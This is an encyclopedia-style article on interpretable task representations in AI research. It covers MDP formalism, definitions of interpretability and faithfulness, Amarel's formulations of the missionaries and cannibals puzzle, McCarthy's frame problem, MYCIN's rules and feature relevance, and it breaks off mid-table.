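# Interpretable representations of tasks as a long-standing goal of artificial intelligence research

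## What an interpretable representation of a task is, and why researchers want one

In artificial intelligence, a task representation is whatever a person, a program or a neural network uses to stand for a task while working on it. For a chess program it may be a grid of squares and a list of legal moves, and for a household robot, a few facts about where things are. Since the 1950s researchers have looked for representations that make a task solvable and that people can also read, check and correct. A representation can meet either of these two aims without meeting the other.

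### Tasks, features and policies

A task is a job for an agent, meaning a person, animal, robot or program that acts. A starting situation, the available actions, their effects and a standard of success define the task. *Nonverbal Task Learning* (Kunda, 2019) divides a task slightly differently, into a format (which inputs and outputs are valid) and a goal (what makes an output a solution), and uses an anecdote to show how much a learner has to get right. An orangutan at Zoo Atlanta saw a picture on a touch screen and then had to pick the matching picture out of several. On the first trial he touched the correct picture, at the top right, and got food. On the second he touched the top right again, but this time it was wrong. When the same trial was repeated with two of the wrong pictures removed, he kept touching the top right, which was now blank. He may have taken the task to be touching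 that spot. Kunda points out that one solved example gave him no reason to think the task was matching pictures instead.

The same difficulty arises in robotics. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) describes a demonstration in which Spot, a four-legged robot, picks up an orange and brings it to a person. The demonstration alone does not show whether the task is to grab an object, to grab an orange, or to give an orange to a user.

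Suppose it is the last of these, and that the home has only two places, a counter and a sofa where the user sits. A feature is one describable or measurable aspect of a situation, such as where the robot is, where the orange is, or what colour the tablecloth is. A feature is relevant if its value can change what the right action is. Here the locations of the robot and the orange are relevant, but the colour of the tablecloth is not. The robot can be in either place, and the orange can be on the counter, in the gripper or in the user's hand, so the relevant features allow 2 × 3 = 6 situations.

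The standard formal model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP, a tuple (S, A, T, R):

- S is the set of states, here the six situations.
- A is the set of actions: drive to the other place, grasp, hand over.
- T gives the transition probabilities. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. If the gripper slips one time in ten, grasping at the counter puts the orange in the gripper with probability 0.9 and changes nothing with probability 0.1.
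- R gives the reward for taking an action in a state: 1 for handing over the orange at the sofa, 0 for everything else.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Many authors add a discount factor γ, at most 1, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. A policy, π: S → A, is a rule that gives an action for each state. A good policy for this task has four parts. If the robot is at the sofa and the orange is on the counter, the robot drives. If both are at the counter, it grasps the orange. If it is at the counter with the orange in its gripper, it drives. If it is at the sofa with the orange in its gripper, it hands the orange over.

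"Feature" and "representation" each have two uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that people who study the insides of neural networks say "feature" both for an internal component, such as a neuron or a direction in the network's activity, and for a property of the input, such as a curve or a positive sentiment. Philosophers call the component the vehicle and the property the content. Below, "feature" means the property in the world. Philosophers reserve "representation" for something inside a system whose function is to carry information about things outside it and so to guide behaviour. Here the word also covers a formulation on paper.

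### Readable by whom, and for what

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, consider a system interpretable if someone can explain or present it in terms a human understands. This definition doesn't specify which human, and they suggest that the kind of explanation that helps depends on the user's expertise and available time. For example, a bedside decision has to be quick, while a scientist may spend days on a model. Zewe (2022), in *Building explainability into the components of machine-learning models*, reports on fieldwork in which two groups of users had opposite preferences. Intensive-care clinicians distrusted summary features, such as the trend of a patient's heart rate, and wanted to see the original values. Learning scientists wanted counts of forum posts and similar activity combined into a single "participation" feature.

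Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, went further and argued that the word had no agreed meaning, so anyone who calls a model interpretable should first define the term. He was writing mainly about models that predict labels, but his distinctions also apply to agents. He separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which offers useful information after the fact but may not show how the model works. Transparency can mean that a person could step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, that each part has an intuitive meaning, or that the training procedure comes with guarantees. The four-line policy for the orange is transparent in the first two senses. A policy of four thousand equally plain lines would take too long to step through, and for this reason Lipton denies that rule lists and decision trees are inherently interpretable.

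A representation can therefore be defined as interpretable if a specified audience can understand it well enough for a specified purpose, such as predicting or correcting the system's behavior. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three ways to test this: with real users on the real task, with lay people on a simplified task, and without people, using a proxy such as the number of features in a model. In one simplified task, people see an explanation and an input and try to predict the system's output. In another, they say what would have to change for the output to be different. A proxy is useful only if researchers have already checked it in tests with people.

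Few papers report such checks, at least for features. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) searched 19 leading conferences and journals and found 106 machine-learning papers, published from 2015 on, that used the phrase "interpretable features" or an equivalent. Of these, 49 claimed to produce interpretable features, but only 18 of the 49 gave a concrete definition of one. Across all 106, 30 offered at least a brief definition or measure, and seven of those amounted to saying that people had chosen the features, or might have. Only one paper directly measured the interpretability of features in a user study. It gave 35 people the formula for each feature and asked them to calculate its value on new data, which tests whether the arithmetic is clear more than whether anyone could use the feature to predict a system's behaviour. Because the search relied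 on particular wording, it misses work that tested readability under another name, but it is still good evidence that researchers used the term loosely.

The same paper describes a case that counts against defining interpretable features as the ones people chose. The researchers worked with child-welfare screeners whose risk model used more than 400 hand-made features, all worded in ordinary language. Most of the screeners' confusion came from the features. One read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Another recorded that both parents' dates of birth were missing. It lowered the predicted risk, and a screener could not imagine why missing dates would protect a child.

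### Readable is not the same as faithful

A person may understand an explanation perfectly and still learn nothing true about the system. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the output. They imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting words in a text. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People who use it do better because the nicer-looking highlights accompany the right answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system chose its answers. So a gain in users' performance, which Doshi-Velez and Kim's most realistic tests measure, shows that an explanation is useful, but not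 whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it to understand a prediction of reoffending.

An account can also be faithful when the method it describes is poor. Suppose the robot finds oranges by driving to the brightest orange patch in view. A faithful account mentions the patch, even though this method will eventually lead the robot to deliver a plastic cup instead. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition that explicitly distinguishes an accurate description of how the model got its answer from a good argument for the right answer.

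It matters a lot whether the agent runs on the same task representation that people read. The four-line policy is both the robot's program and its description. Lipton describes a different arrangement, in which one model learns to choose actions in a game and a second learns to describe the first one's internal state by imitating human players' explanations. The second model's descriptions may be plausible and still misrepresent the agent's decisions. Even a representation that the agent runs on needs checking, since a variable that a programmer named "holding orange" may in practice respond to any round object. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs evidence. They also expect that no explanation simpler than the system will be perfectly faithful, because it loses information, so they call for assessing faithfulness by degree.

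### Reasons for wanting such representations

Some of the motives are about making learning and planning easier, rather than helping human readers. Adding ten yes-or-no facts about the kitchen to the example, such as whether the lamp is on or the window is open, increases the number of states from six to 6 × 2¹⁰ = 6,144, though the best action depends on none of the additions. *The Value of Abstraction* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2019) points out that the resources needed for learning and planning grow exponentially as problems grow. Its example is a hiker who thinks "cross the river, then walk to camp" and would make no progress by planning each rotation of the left leg. Simplifying may lead to a worse plan, as the simple route via a landmark can be longer than one the hiker would find by learning every rock and tree.

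Researchers also want these representations to help agents transfer what they learn to new tasks. A robot that has learned to fetch "the requested object" has already learned part of how to fetch a hat. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the abstractions that help with transfer focus on what is relevant and common to several tasks. *Abstraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes the limited transfer of agents that learn by trial and reward with deep networks to a lack of sufficiently general abstractions, but states this as a belief, not an established result.

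Neither motive requires that anyone be able to read the representation. Ho and colleagues mention the need to communicate with others only at the end, as a pressure for future work to study.

People who instruct or correct an agent often know which features of a task matter, even when a demonstration cannot show this. In one version of Peng and colleagues' method, a language model proposes the relevant features for a robot's task, and a person may then add or remove some. This only works if the person can read the list. Some features are also hard to specify in language, and Peng and colleagues give the speed of a movement as an example.

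The remaining motive is to check what a system is optimising. Doshi-Velez and Kim trace the need for interpretability to incomplete problem formulations. Designers cannot write down everything they want, so they optimise a stand-in. A clinical system might be optimised for cholesterol control without accounting for whether patients will keep to the treatment. It would still score very well, because the score also measures only cholesterol control, so somebody has to read the objective to notice what is missing. Doshi-Velez and Kim see no need for explanations where errors have no serious consequences, or where long use has validated a system, as with the sorting of postal codes.

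### Konidaris's dilemma

In *On the necessity of abstraction*, Konidaris (2019) makes the best-developed case for task-specific representations. He starts with AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in about four hours by playing against itself, without specialist chess knowledge. The formulation of the problem still contained some human knowledge. AlphaZero received the board as an 8 × 8 array, with each square empty or holding one of six kinds of piece in one of two colours, and its only actions were legal moves. A robot with a camera and motors instead receives high-resolution colour images and can send commands to its joints. Konidaris shows three chessboards that look very different but hold the same position, which the robot would have to recognise as the same state of the game.

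His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. An agent that can do many kinds of task needs rich senses and fine-grained control of its body, because no single small formulation serves for chess, juggling and driving across a country.
2. Many of these tasks are feasible only in a small formulation specific to the task.
3. Nobody can hand the agent a suitable formulation for every task it will meet.
4. Therefore a generally intelligent agent must be able to build task-specific abstract representations for itself.

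Formally, he models the agent's whole existence as one enormous MDP, the "ego-MDP", whose reward changes with the current task. To get from the ego-MDP to something like AlphaZero's chess, the agent needs both state abstraction and action abstraction. State abstraction treats many detailed situations as one, and it has its own mathematical theory. Action abstraction bundles motor commands into skills such as opening a cupboard.

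Premise 3 is hard to dispute. *Learning Abstract and Transferable Representations for Planning* (2022) adds that a designer cannot stay with an agent for its whole life to supply formulations whenever it needs them. Premise 2 goes back at least to Saul Amarel's reformulations of a single puzzle in the 1960s, but it has an apparent counterexample. Deep networks have learned to play many Atari video games directly from the pixels, without any apparent small formulation. Konidaris replies that the layers of such a network transform the pixels into a new representation and that the policy depends only on this representation, so the success probably comes at least partly from abstraction. This reply is reasonable, but it defends premise 2 by counting a vector of network activity as a formulation, and a person cannot simply read facts about the game off such a vector.

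This is where the argument stops short of interpretability. Its conclusion concerns compact representations, and to reach readable ones it would need a further premise:

(R) A representation compact enough to make a task feasible is also one that people can read.

R is true of the chessboard array. It would be true quite generally if very different learners tended to settle on the concepts that people use, but that is an empirical question, and Konidaris's argument does not address it. Nor does R hold automatically in practice. *Combined Reinforcement Learning via Abstract Representations* (2018) trains an agent to compress what it observes into an abstract state. For cases where people want to make sense of that state, the method has an extra, optional training term. It compares the predicted change in a few chosen components of the state with a direction v(a) that the researchers have picked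 for action a, and it lowers the loss as the angle between the two shrinks:

L = −cos(predicted change, v(a))

A person can then see which number changes when the agent takes a given action, though the number is still unlabeled. A representation can also be readable without being useful for planning, as with a full inventory of the kitchen that a person can read line by line.

This means the case for readability has to rest on the needs of the people who instruct, correct and check the agent. It is not an objection to Konidaris, who asked what a capable agent needs.

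### Five questions for a full account

Those people may need much more than a list of relevant features. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats state spaces, transition functions and reward functions as separate things that designers can make interpretable, which suggests asking about each part of a task separately. The five questions below do this. They are this reference's own standard, and none of the works discussed above proposes them.

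| Question | Place in the formal model | Answer for the orange |
|---|---|---|
| What matters? | The features that make up S | Where the robot is and where the orange is |
| What counts as success? | R, with the discount factor | The user receives the orange |
| What do actions do? | A and T | Driving changes the robot's place; grasping works nine times in ten |
| How should the agent choose? | The policy π | The four lines given earlier |
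| Why, and within what limits? | None | The user wanted a snack; the rules fail if the orange rolls onto the floor |

The MDP does not represent the last question, so it is easy to overlook. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Those patients did die less often in the records, because they had received more aggressive treatment. A doctor who could read every feature and weight would have seen that asthma lowered the score, but would not have known why, or that the pattern would no longer hold once a hospital used the score to decide who gets the aggressive treatment.

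## Tasks described by hand in early AI, 1957 to 1991

In the first decades of AI research, people could usually read a program's description of its task because a person had written it. Programmers decided which objects to mention, which actions to allow and what counted as success, and encoded these choices as symbols. But the descriptions often left out much of what a reader would need to know about the task.

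### The General Problem Solver and the advice taker

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver, or GPS, in 1957. They separated the problem-solving method from the task description, so that one program could work on both logic exercises and river-crossing puzzles. A task description for GPS listed the objects, the operators that turn one object into another, the ways two objects can differ, and which operators reduce which differences. GPS compared the current object with the goal, picked a difference and tried an operator that reduces it. If the operator could not yet be applied, GPS set a subgoal of changing the object so that it could. Newell and Simon called this means-ends analysis.

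People could also read the record of a run. *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* includes part of one from a logic exercise. GPS drops one subgoal and prints the reason, that it is no easier than a previous one. Near the end, GPS has (P ∨ Q)·R and needs (Q ∨ P)·R. It sets the goal of reducing the difference between the left-hand parts, applies a rule that swaps the two sides of an "or", and finds the result identical to the target. The record shows how GPS chose its steps, but not why anyone should trust the table of differences, which the user supplied.

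In 1958 John McCarthy proposed a program called the advice taker. Its user would describe the world in sentences of formal logic, and the program would deduce what to do. McCarthy's example was getting from a desk at home to the airport. The premises state where the desk, the car and the airport are, and when a person can walk or drive from one place to another. The program deduces an instruction from these premises, such as walking to the car, and carries it out. In a progress report from MIT, McCarthy and Minsky described the plan as a way to instruct a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences. The plan was attractive because someone who knew nothing about the program's code could correct it by adding a sentence.

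McCarthy (1970) compared the two designs in *Relations Between Representations of Problems*. He argued that problems arise naturally as sentences, but that searching for a solution is often more convenient in a space of states like the one GPS used. Someone therefore has to convert the sentences into states, and the missionaries and cannibals puzzle became the standard example of how much this step involves.

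### Amarel's six formulations

Amarel's *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions* (1968) gives six formulations of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, each meant to make it easier to solve or to prepare for a formulation that would. The first is the puzzle in words. Three missionaries and three cannibals want to cross a river from left to right. Their boat holds two, and each of them can row it. If cannibals outnumber the missionaries present on either bank or in the boat, the cannibals eat those missionaries. The solver has to find the shortest safe sequence of crossings.

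The second formulation names each person and records where they are, with expressions such as at(m₁, left) and on(c₁, boat). The simplest actions are loading one person, moving the boat and unloading one person. Six people and a boat that holds at most two can then be arranged in 992 ways, including those in which the missionaries are not safe.

Amarel then proved that the puzzle's safety condition for the boat is redundant. Let M and C be the numbers of missionaries and cannibals on the left bank. If there are missionaries on both banks, safety on the left requires M ≥ C, and safety on the right requires 3 − M ≥ 3 − C, so M = C. Both banks are therefore safe exactly when M = 0, M = 3 or M = C. Amarel checked every crossing between two such arrangements and found that the boat always carries only cannibals, equal numbers of both, or more missionaries than cannibals, so it is safe too. A program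 can therefore treat loading, crossing and unloading as a single action, and no state has to place anyone in the boat. The six people and the boat are each on one of two banks, which gives 2⁷ = 128 states.

The third formulation drops the individuals' names. The safety condition depends only on how many missionaries and cannibals are on each bank, so Amarel described a state by three numbers (M, C, B), where M and C are the numbers of missionaries and cannibals on the left bank, and B is 1 if the boat is on the left and 0 otherwise. The counts for the right bank follow by subtraction. The start is (3, 3, 1), the goal is (0, 0, 0), and a crossing adds or subtracts a boatload. There are 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states. Dropping the names also reduces the possible boatloads from 21 choices of one or two named people to five.

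Of these 32 states, 20 are safe: four with M = 0, four with M = 3 and two with M = C = 1 or 2, each with the boat on either side. Legal crossings from the start reach only 16 of the 20. In two of the other four, the boat is on an empty bank. In the remaining two, all the missionaries are on one bank with the boat and all the cannibals are on the other. To reach either state, one or two missionaries would have had to row over from the cannibals' bank, where they would have been outnumbered. Amarel's search graph shows 15 states because it omits (0, 1, 1), which occurs only if someone rows back after the puzzle is solved.

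| What the description distinguishes | States |
|---|---|
| Named people, on a bank or in the boat | 992 |
| Named people, on the banks only | 128 |
| Head counts on the left bank | 32 |
| Head counts that are safe | 20 |
| Safe head counts reachable from the start | 16 |

The fourth formulation replaces the search for a path with the search for a proof that (0, 0, 0) is attainable from (3, 3, 1). Each legal crossing turns this statement into a similar one with a new starting point, and the proof is finished when the starting point matches the goal. The states and the search stay the same, and Amarel acknowledged that the change brought no advantage by itself on this puzzle. He introduced it because it made the logic of the next step clearer.

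Four plans tie for the shortest, with eleven crossings each. One of them, with each state written as three digits, is

331 → 310 → 321 → 300 → 311 → 110 → 221 → 020 → 031 → 010 → 021 → 000.

A computer easily solves the missionaries and cannibals puzzle by trying every possible move. Amarel noted that people find it relatively hard, partly because they run out of memory and partly because they avoid moves that look like a step backwards. People tend to get stuck at the sixth crossing, from 110 to 221, which returns a missionary and a cannibal to the left bank. The only other legal move at that point undoes the fifth crossing.

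For the fifth formulation Amarel used a symmetry: a film of a solution looks like a solution when it runs backwards. He defined a mapping

θ(M, C, B) = (3 − M, 3 − C, 1 − B)

and proved that if a boatload takes state s to state s′, the same boatload takes θ(s′) to θ(s). For example, two missionaries crossing takes 311 to 110, so two missionaries crossing must also take 221 to 020. A program that knows this needs to search only the first five crossings. The mapping supplies the last five, and the crossing from 110 to 221 joins the two halves.

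Amarel got the sixth formulation by plotting the states on a grid, with the number of missionaries (M) on one axis and the number of cannibals (C) on the other. The safe points formed a Z, with bars at M = 3 and M = 0 and a diagonal at M = C. The solution moves along the first bar, jumps to the diagonal and then to the second bar, and moves along that to the goal. The grid makes it easy to see that the awkward sixth crossing serves to keep the path on the diagonal.

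He also used the grid to reason about larger puzzles with N missionaries, N cannibals and a boat for k people. Two jumps cover the distance only if k ≥ (N + 1)/2. This explains why five missionaries and five cannibals can't cross in a boat for two. A search would show this only by running out of moves. With k ≥ 4, the boat can repeatedly take two of each across and bring one of each back, so any number can cross.

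Amarel turned the slides and jumps into new actions, each standing for a routine of crossings. In his example, nine missionaries and one cannibal start on the left bank and eight cannibals on the right, and the two groups must change places using a boat that holds four. Describing the problem by head counts gives 2 × 10² = 200 states. The new actions connect at most nine of these states and yield three candidate plans, of 15, 21 and 27 crossings. The individual crossings are then straightforward to fill in.

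### Discarding features and discovering structure

Of these changes, only removing the names discards features because they are irrelevant. Exchanging two missionaries never changes which crossings are safe. The right-bank counts are relevant, but they repeat information in the left-bank counts. Whether someone is in the boat also looks relevant, and Amarel could remove it only after proving that it adds nothing to the conditions on the banks.

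The symmetry, the Z and the long moves are discoveries about how states and actions are related. The relevant features are the number of missionaries on the left, the number of cannibals on the left and the position of the boat. These stay the same from the third formulation to the sixth, but solving a large puzzle goes from requiring a search through hundreds of states to requiring almost no search. On this puzzle, at least, finding the relevant features is about half of what Amarel did.

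He thought that machines could take over some of this work. A theorem prover of the time could establish that the boat condition was redundant, and a program could fairly easily be made to look for redundant conditions. He also thought it feasible for a machine to make the whole step from names to head counts. His second formulation already stated the safety rules in terms of group sizes, so a program could detect that the rules never used the names. Machines could prove a suspected symmetry, and he thought programs that search for symmetries could be built soon. But he considered very little to be known about how a machine might choose the basic vocabulary or a useful layout for the states.

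The grid contains the same head counts as the triples, but Amarel reported that people solved the puzzle much more easily when it appeared as a path across the grid. He based this on his experience and gave no numbers. If he was right, representations of the same size can differ a lot in how easily people use them, so a compact representation may not be a readable one. He left open whether the grid would help a machine discover patterns or only suited human perception.

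### A description that survives changes

In his working notes, *Representation of the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem* (1972), McCarthy accepted that the head counts are excellent for search, but described them as "not the problem but the solution". A person who reads the puzzle knows some facts about rivers, boats and rowing, and has to work out that three numbers are enough, so a programmer who supplies those numbers has already done much of the work.

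McCarthy and Hayes introduced the distinction in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). They divide intelligence into an epistemological part, which represents the world so that solutions follow from the facts, and a heuristic part, which finds the solutions. Most AI research had dealt with the heuristic part. Another set of McCarthy's notes, *Notes on the Missionaries and Cannibals* (1978), describes the program he wanted, which would read the puzzle in English, arrive at Amarel's representation by itself, solve the puzzle, defend its solution against objections and solve modified versions.

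McCarthy called the last ability elaboration tolerance. *Abstraction as a Form of Elaboration Tolerance* quotes a definition of it as accepting changes to a representation of facts "without starting all over". In *Notes on Elaboration Tolerance and Reifying Contexts*, McCarthy (1988) described his draft as a first attempt to treat the idea systematically. He later collected 19 variants of the puzzle as test cases.

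In one variant, only one of the missionaries and one of the cannibals can row. Some of the identities that Amarel discarded now matter, because the solver has to track which bank each rower is on, and this raises the number of states from 32 to 72. None of the eleven-crossing plans works, since each would need a cannibal who can't row to bring the boat back alone at the eighth crossing. The shortest plan now takes thirteen crossings. Written as head counts, its middle is 311 → 110 → 221 → 110 → 221 → 020, which looks like a pointless loop, although different people are on each bank the second time. Amarel's search abandons any line that returns to an earlier state, so with head counts it would never find this plan and would instead return one of the eleven-crossing plans, which no longer work.

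Another variant adds a bridge. In his 1972 notes, McCarthy observed that someone advising real travellers would ask about a bridge, while someone reading the puzzle would rule the question out. The triples cannot represent the bridge, because their only actions are the five boatloads. A description in sentences can state that it exists. But in ordinary logic, adding a sentence never removes a conclusion, so a program that had concluded the boat was the only way across would now hold a contradiction. To address this, McCarthy proposed circumscription in 1980, a rule for assuming that the things known to have some property are the only ones that have it. *Circumscription*, a later summary, explains that the program can then legitimately withdraw its earlier conclusion when the sentence about the bridge is added.

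Facts written as sentences can still be wrong. In McCarthy's 1978 notes, one formula makes a situation unacceptable whenever cannibals outnumber missionaries on a bank. It omits the exception for a bank with no missionaries, so the puzzle has no solution. McCarthy calls the translation defective in the notes, though for other reasons. A reader can find the mistake by comparing the formula with the puzzle, which is one practical benefit of a readable description.

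### The frame problem

Descriptions in sentences also have a problem that head counts avoid, which McCarthy and Hayes found while formalising a phone call. In their example, a person who has a telephone and a phone book looks up a number and dials it. They wrote down what each action achieves and tried to prove that the call would succeed. The proof failed because nothing in the premises implied that the caller would still have the telephone after looking up the number, or that the person being called would still be at home.

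They could repair it by adding sentences about what looking up a number leaves unchanged, but each action may need one such sentence for every feature that can change, so n actions and m features could require mn sentences. The robot that fetches an orange has three actions and two relevant features. Adding ten irrelevant facts about the kitchen could bring the total to as many as 3 × 12 = 36 sentences, most of them as trivial as "grasping the orange does not switch off the lamp". McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem.

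These statements are also easy to get wrong. The rowing rule in McCarthy's 1972 notes moves the passengers to the opposite bank and places everyone else on the bank the boat has just left. This is correct for the first crossing, but on the second it also moves the people who had stayed on the left bank to the right, when it should have left them where they were.

As one remedy, McCarthy and Hayes suggested attaching a list of features to a "frame", stating only which ones an action changes, and presuming the rest unchanged. Subtraction on Amarel's triples does this automatically. They also saw that this remedy doesn't cover everything that could prevent a phone call. The page with the number may be missing, the phone system may be out of order, or the caller may be blind, and one can always think of another exception. To handle such exceptions, they proposed an operator meaning "normally",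 but warned that the idea was tentative and might prove useless.

Later logics handled the frame problem much better. In *Elaboration Tolerance through Object-Orientation*, Gustafsson and Kvarnström (2003) used a logic in which designers declare most features persistent, so a feature keeps its value from one moment to the next unless a statement assigns a new one. They credited this family of logics with a robust solution to the frame problem, and applied their method to all 19 of McCarthy's variants. They also noticed that such descriptions become harder to read as they grow. Their introductory example, about a gun and a turkey that hides from noise, takes nine statements, and nothing in them indicates that "hiding" describes the turkey and "loaded" the gun. They therefore grouped the statements by object, as programmers do in object-oriented languages.

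### MYCIN's readable rules

Expert systems used hand-written descriptions for tasks that require professional judgment. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s, advised doctors on diagnosing infections and choosing antibiotics. Its knowledge was largely written as if-then rules. Rule 543, for instance, applies when a patient has bacterial meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids. The conclusion is that there is some evidence for *E. coli* (certainty factor 0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

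*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes how MYCIN mostly reasoned backwards. It started from a goal, such as identifying the organism, found the rules that could settle it, and then tried to establish their conditions, asking the doctor where necessary. It could also explain its questions. Clancey reprints an example in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article. MYCIN asks whether a patient is a compromised host, meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. When the doctor types WHY, MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed. A second WHY produces the explanation that immunosuppression bears on whether the patient has received corticosteroids, and a third displays Rule 543.

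These answers came from the rules MYCIN was using, so they were faithful to its inference steps as well as readable. The certainty factors were less clear than they looked because, according to Clancey, they usually combined the strength of the evidence with the importance of considering a diagnosis when choosing treatment. A doctor who saw only "0.4" could not separate the two.

### What the rules left out

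William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students through a program called GUIDON. He had expected MYCIN's explanation facility to do much of the teaching and was surprised by how little it could help a student. MYCIN answered a WHY question by stating which rule needed a piece of information and what that rule would conclude. It could not explain why the rule was correct, or why the program was trying one possibility before another. Clancey argued that the rules left out three kinds of knowledge, which he called strategy, structure and support.

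Strategy is the plan behind the order of reasoning. The order of conditions within a rule could reflect part of that plan without stating it. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, gives the example of a rule that checks the patient's age before checking for alcoholism. The age check comes first because young children are rarely alcoholics, but that reason is not written anywhere. Other orderings had no such reason. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which depended on when somebody had entered them, so a student who looked for a medical strategy in that order would have been misled.

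Structure is the set of categories that organises the rules. Rule 543 lists three organisms by name but leaves out that they are all gram-negative rods, a class of bacteria, and unusual causes of meningitis. A doctor who knows this can see that the rule follows a more general practice of considering unusual organisms when a patient's defences are weak.

Support is the reason a rule is true. Clancey's best-known example is a single line:

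If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline.

Anyone can read and apply this rule. Clancey could too when he joined the project in 1975, but he wrote an essay asking why it was so difficult to understand. The rule omits the reason for it, which is that tetracycline deposits in developing bones and can permanently blacken a child's teeth. The age in the rule, given as seven in Clancey's later account, is only a convenient sign of whether the patient is still at risk.

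Knowing the reason for the rule matters when a case is unusual. Suppose a six-year-old has a life-threatening infection and tetracycline is the only suitable drug available. A doctor who knows that the drug discolours children's teeth can weigh that harm against the risk of death. Neither MYCIN nor a student can tell from the rule alone whether tetracycline would kill the child or only discolour the child's teeth. In terms of the five questions for a full account, the rule shows that age matters and what to do about it, but gives no reason or limits.

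Clancey found that physicians often could not explain why rules they believed and followed were correct, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not recalling steps they had consciously taken. Adding the missing justifications to rules like MYCIN's would therefore have required more than writing down arguments that experts already had in mind. In many cases, the project would have had to construct the arguments from medical science.

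### NEOMYCIN, XPLAIN and the cost of building by hand

Clancey responded by reorganising the knowledge. He and Letsinger redesigned the system as NEOMYCIN, taking the diagnostic strategy out of the medical rules and stating it separately, as meta-rules that do not mention particular diseases. A meta-rule can make the program consider factors that widen the range of possible diagnoses, and the medical knowledge specifies those factors, such as steroids or alcoholism. A student can read the strategy once instead of inferring it from the order of many conditions. NEOMYCIN was meant partly as a psychological model of diagnosis, so that a teaching program could compare a student's questions with it.

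William Swartout, at MIT, worked on programs that could justify their advice. His system XPLAIN, published in 1983, rebuilt an older program that advised doctors on doses of the heart drug digitalis. Swartout wrote down causal facts about the drug and general principles of treatment, and an automatic programmer derived the advice program from them. XPLAIN kept a record of the derivation and used it to answer questions. The older program asked for a patient's calcium level and lowered the dose if it was high, but gave no reason. XPLAIN could explain that high calcium and digitalis both make heart muscle more likely to fire on its own, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm, because the instruction to lower the dose had been derived from that fact.

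This solves the tetracycline problem in principle, for rules that someone can derive from stated facts. But people now have to write more, because they must supply the facts, the principles, and the means of turning both into a program.

Even the simpler systems took a lot of work. Clancey recalled in 1993 that between 1975 and 1977 MYCIN's developers produced and tested versions of one component, which had to represent several cultures taken from the same part of the body at different times. They had to formulate new concepts and causal models, so he thought they had taken part in medical science as well as programming. The meanings of the concepts also tended to broaden as people added rules. Clancey had once thought a principled representation could prevent this, but he later came to see it as inherent in the way representations change.

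Making knowledge more explicit also had drawbacks. NEOMYCIN had a meta-rule for generalising questions, which meant asking about a broad category before its details. Replacing this rule with the conditions that justify it, for instance that the doctor is in a hurry and the finding is rare, would require the program to know whether the doctor is in a hurry and how rare every finding is. The program would also stop applying the rule in useful situations that its designers had not listed. Clancey also gave up the idea that a justification permanently settles why a rule is correct. He came to treat it as a design rationale, a record of what users had found wrong with the previous version.

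By 1991 some researchers objected to describing tasks by hand. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued in *Intelligence without Representation* that researchers were doing the abstraction themselves, which he considered the hard part of intelligence, and leaving programs little to do except search. Konidaris later concluded from this that a general agent has to build its own representations. The head-count version of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle illustrates Brooks's complaint. It reaches the program already reduced to 16 reachable states, and McCarthy remarked in his 1978 notes that any search will do.

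## Relevance and state abstraction as mathematics

In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, Amarel could drop the individuals' names because he had shown that they never affect which crossings are safe. Later researchers wanted a general version of that argument. They had definitions of what makes a feature matter to a prediction by the late 1990s, and by the mid-2000s they also had a classification of the ways an agent can treat different situations as the same, with proofs of when this is safe.

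### Strong and weak relevance

In prediction, a program learns to label cases from their features. It might be given the age, weight and blood pressure of many patients, along with whether each has heart disease, and then have to label new patients. Extra features can make its predictions worse. They would do no harm if the program had all the probabilities, because it could ignore the useless features, but real learning programs have only a sample of cases and pick up accidental patterns in it. Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, describe an artificial problem with six features, three of them irrelevant. C4.5, a well-known program that learns decision trees, built a tree with 15 tests, five of them on irrelevant features, and mislabelled 24.3% of cases. When given only the three relevant features, it mislabelled 11.1%.

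Kohavi and John define two degrees of relevance. Let Y be the label, Xᵢ one feature, and Sᵢ all the other features. Xᵢ is strongly relevant if, for some combination of values that can occur,

p(Y = y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, Sᵢ = sᵢ) ≠ p(Y = y | Sᵢ = sᵢ).

In other words, someone who already knows every other feature would sometimes change their prediction on learning Xᵢ. A feature is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but the inequality holds when some subset of the other features replaces Sᵢ. Such a feature helps only when certain others are missing. All remaining features are irrelevant.

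A lamp controlled by a switch at each end of a staircase shows why the definition includes the other features. The lamp is on exactly when one switch is up and the other is down. Logicians call this relation exclusive or and write it Y = X₁ ⊕ X₂. Suppose all four combinations of switch positions are equally likely.

| Known | Probability that the lamp is on |
|---|---|
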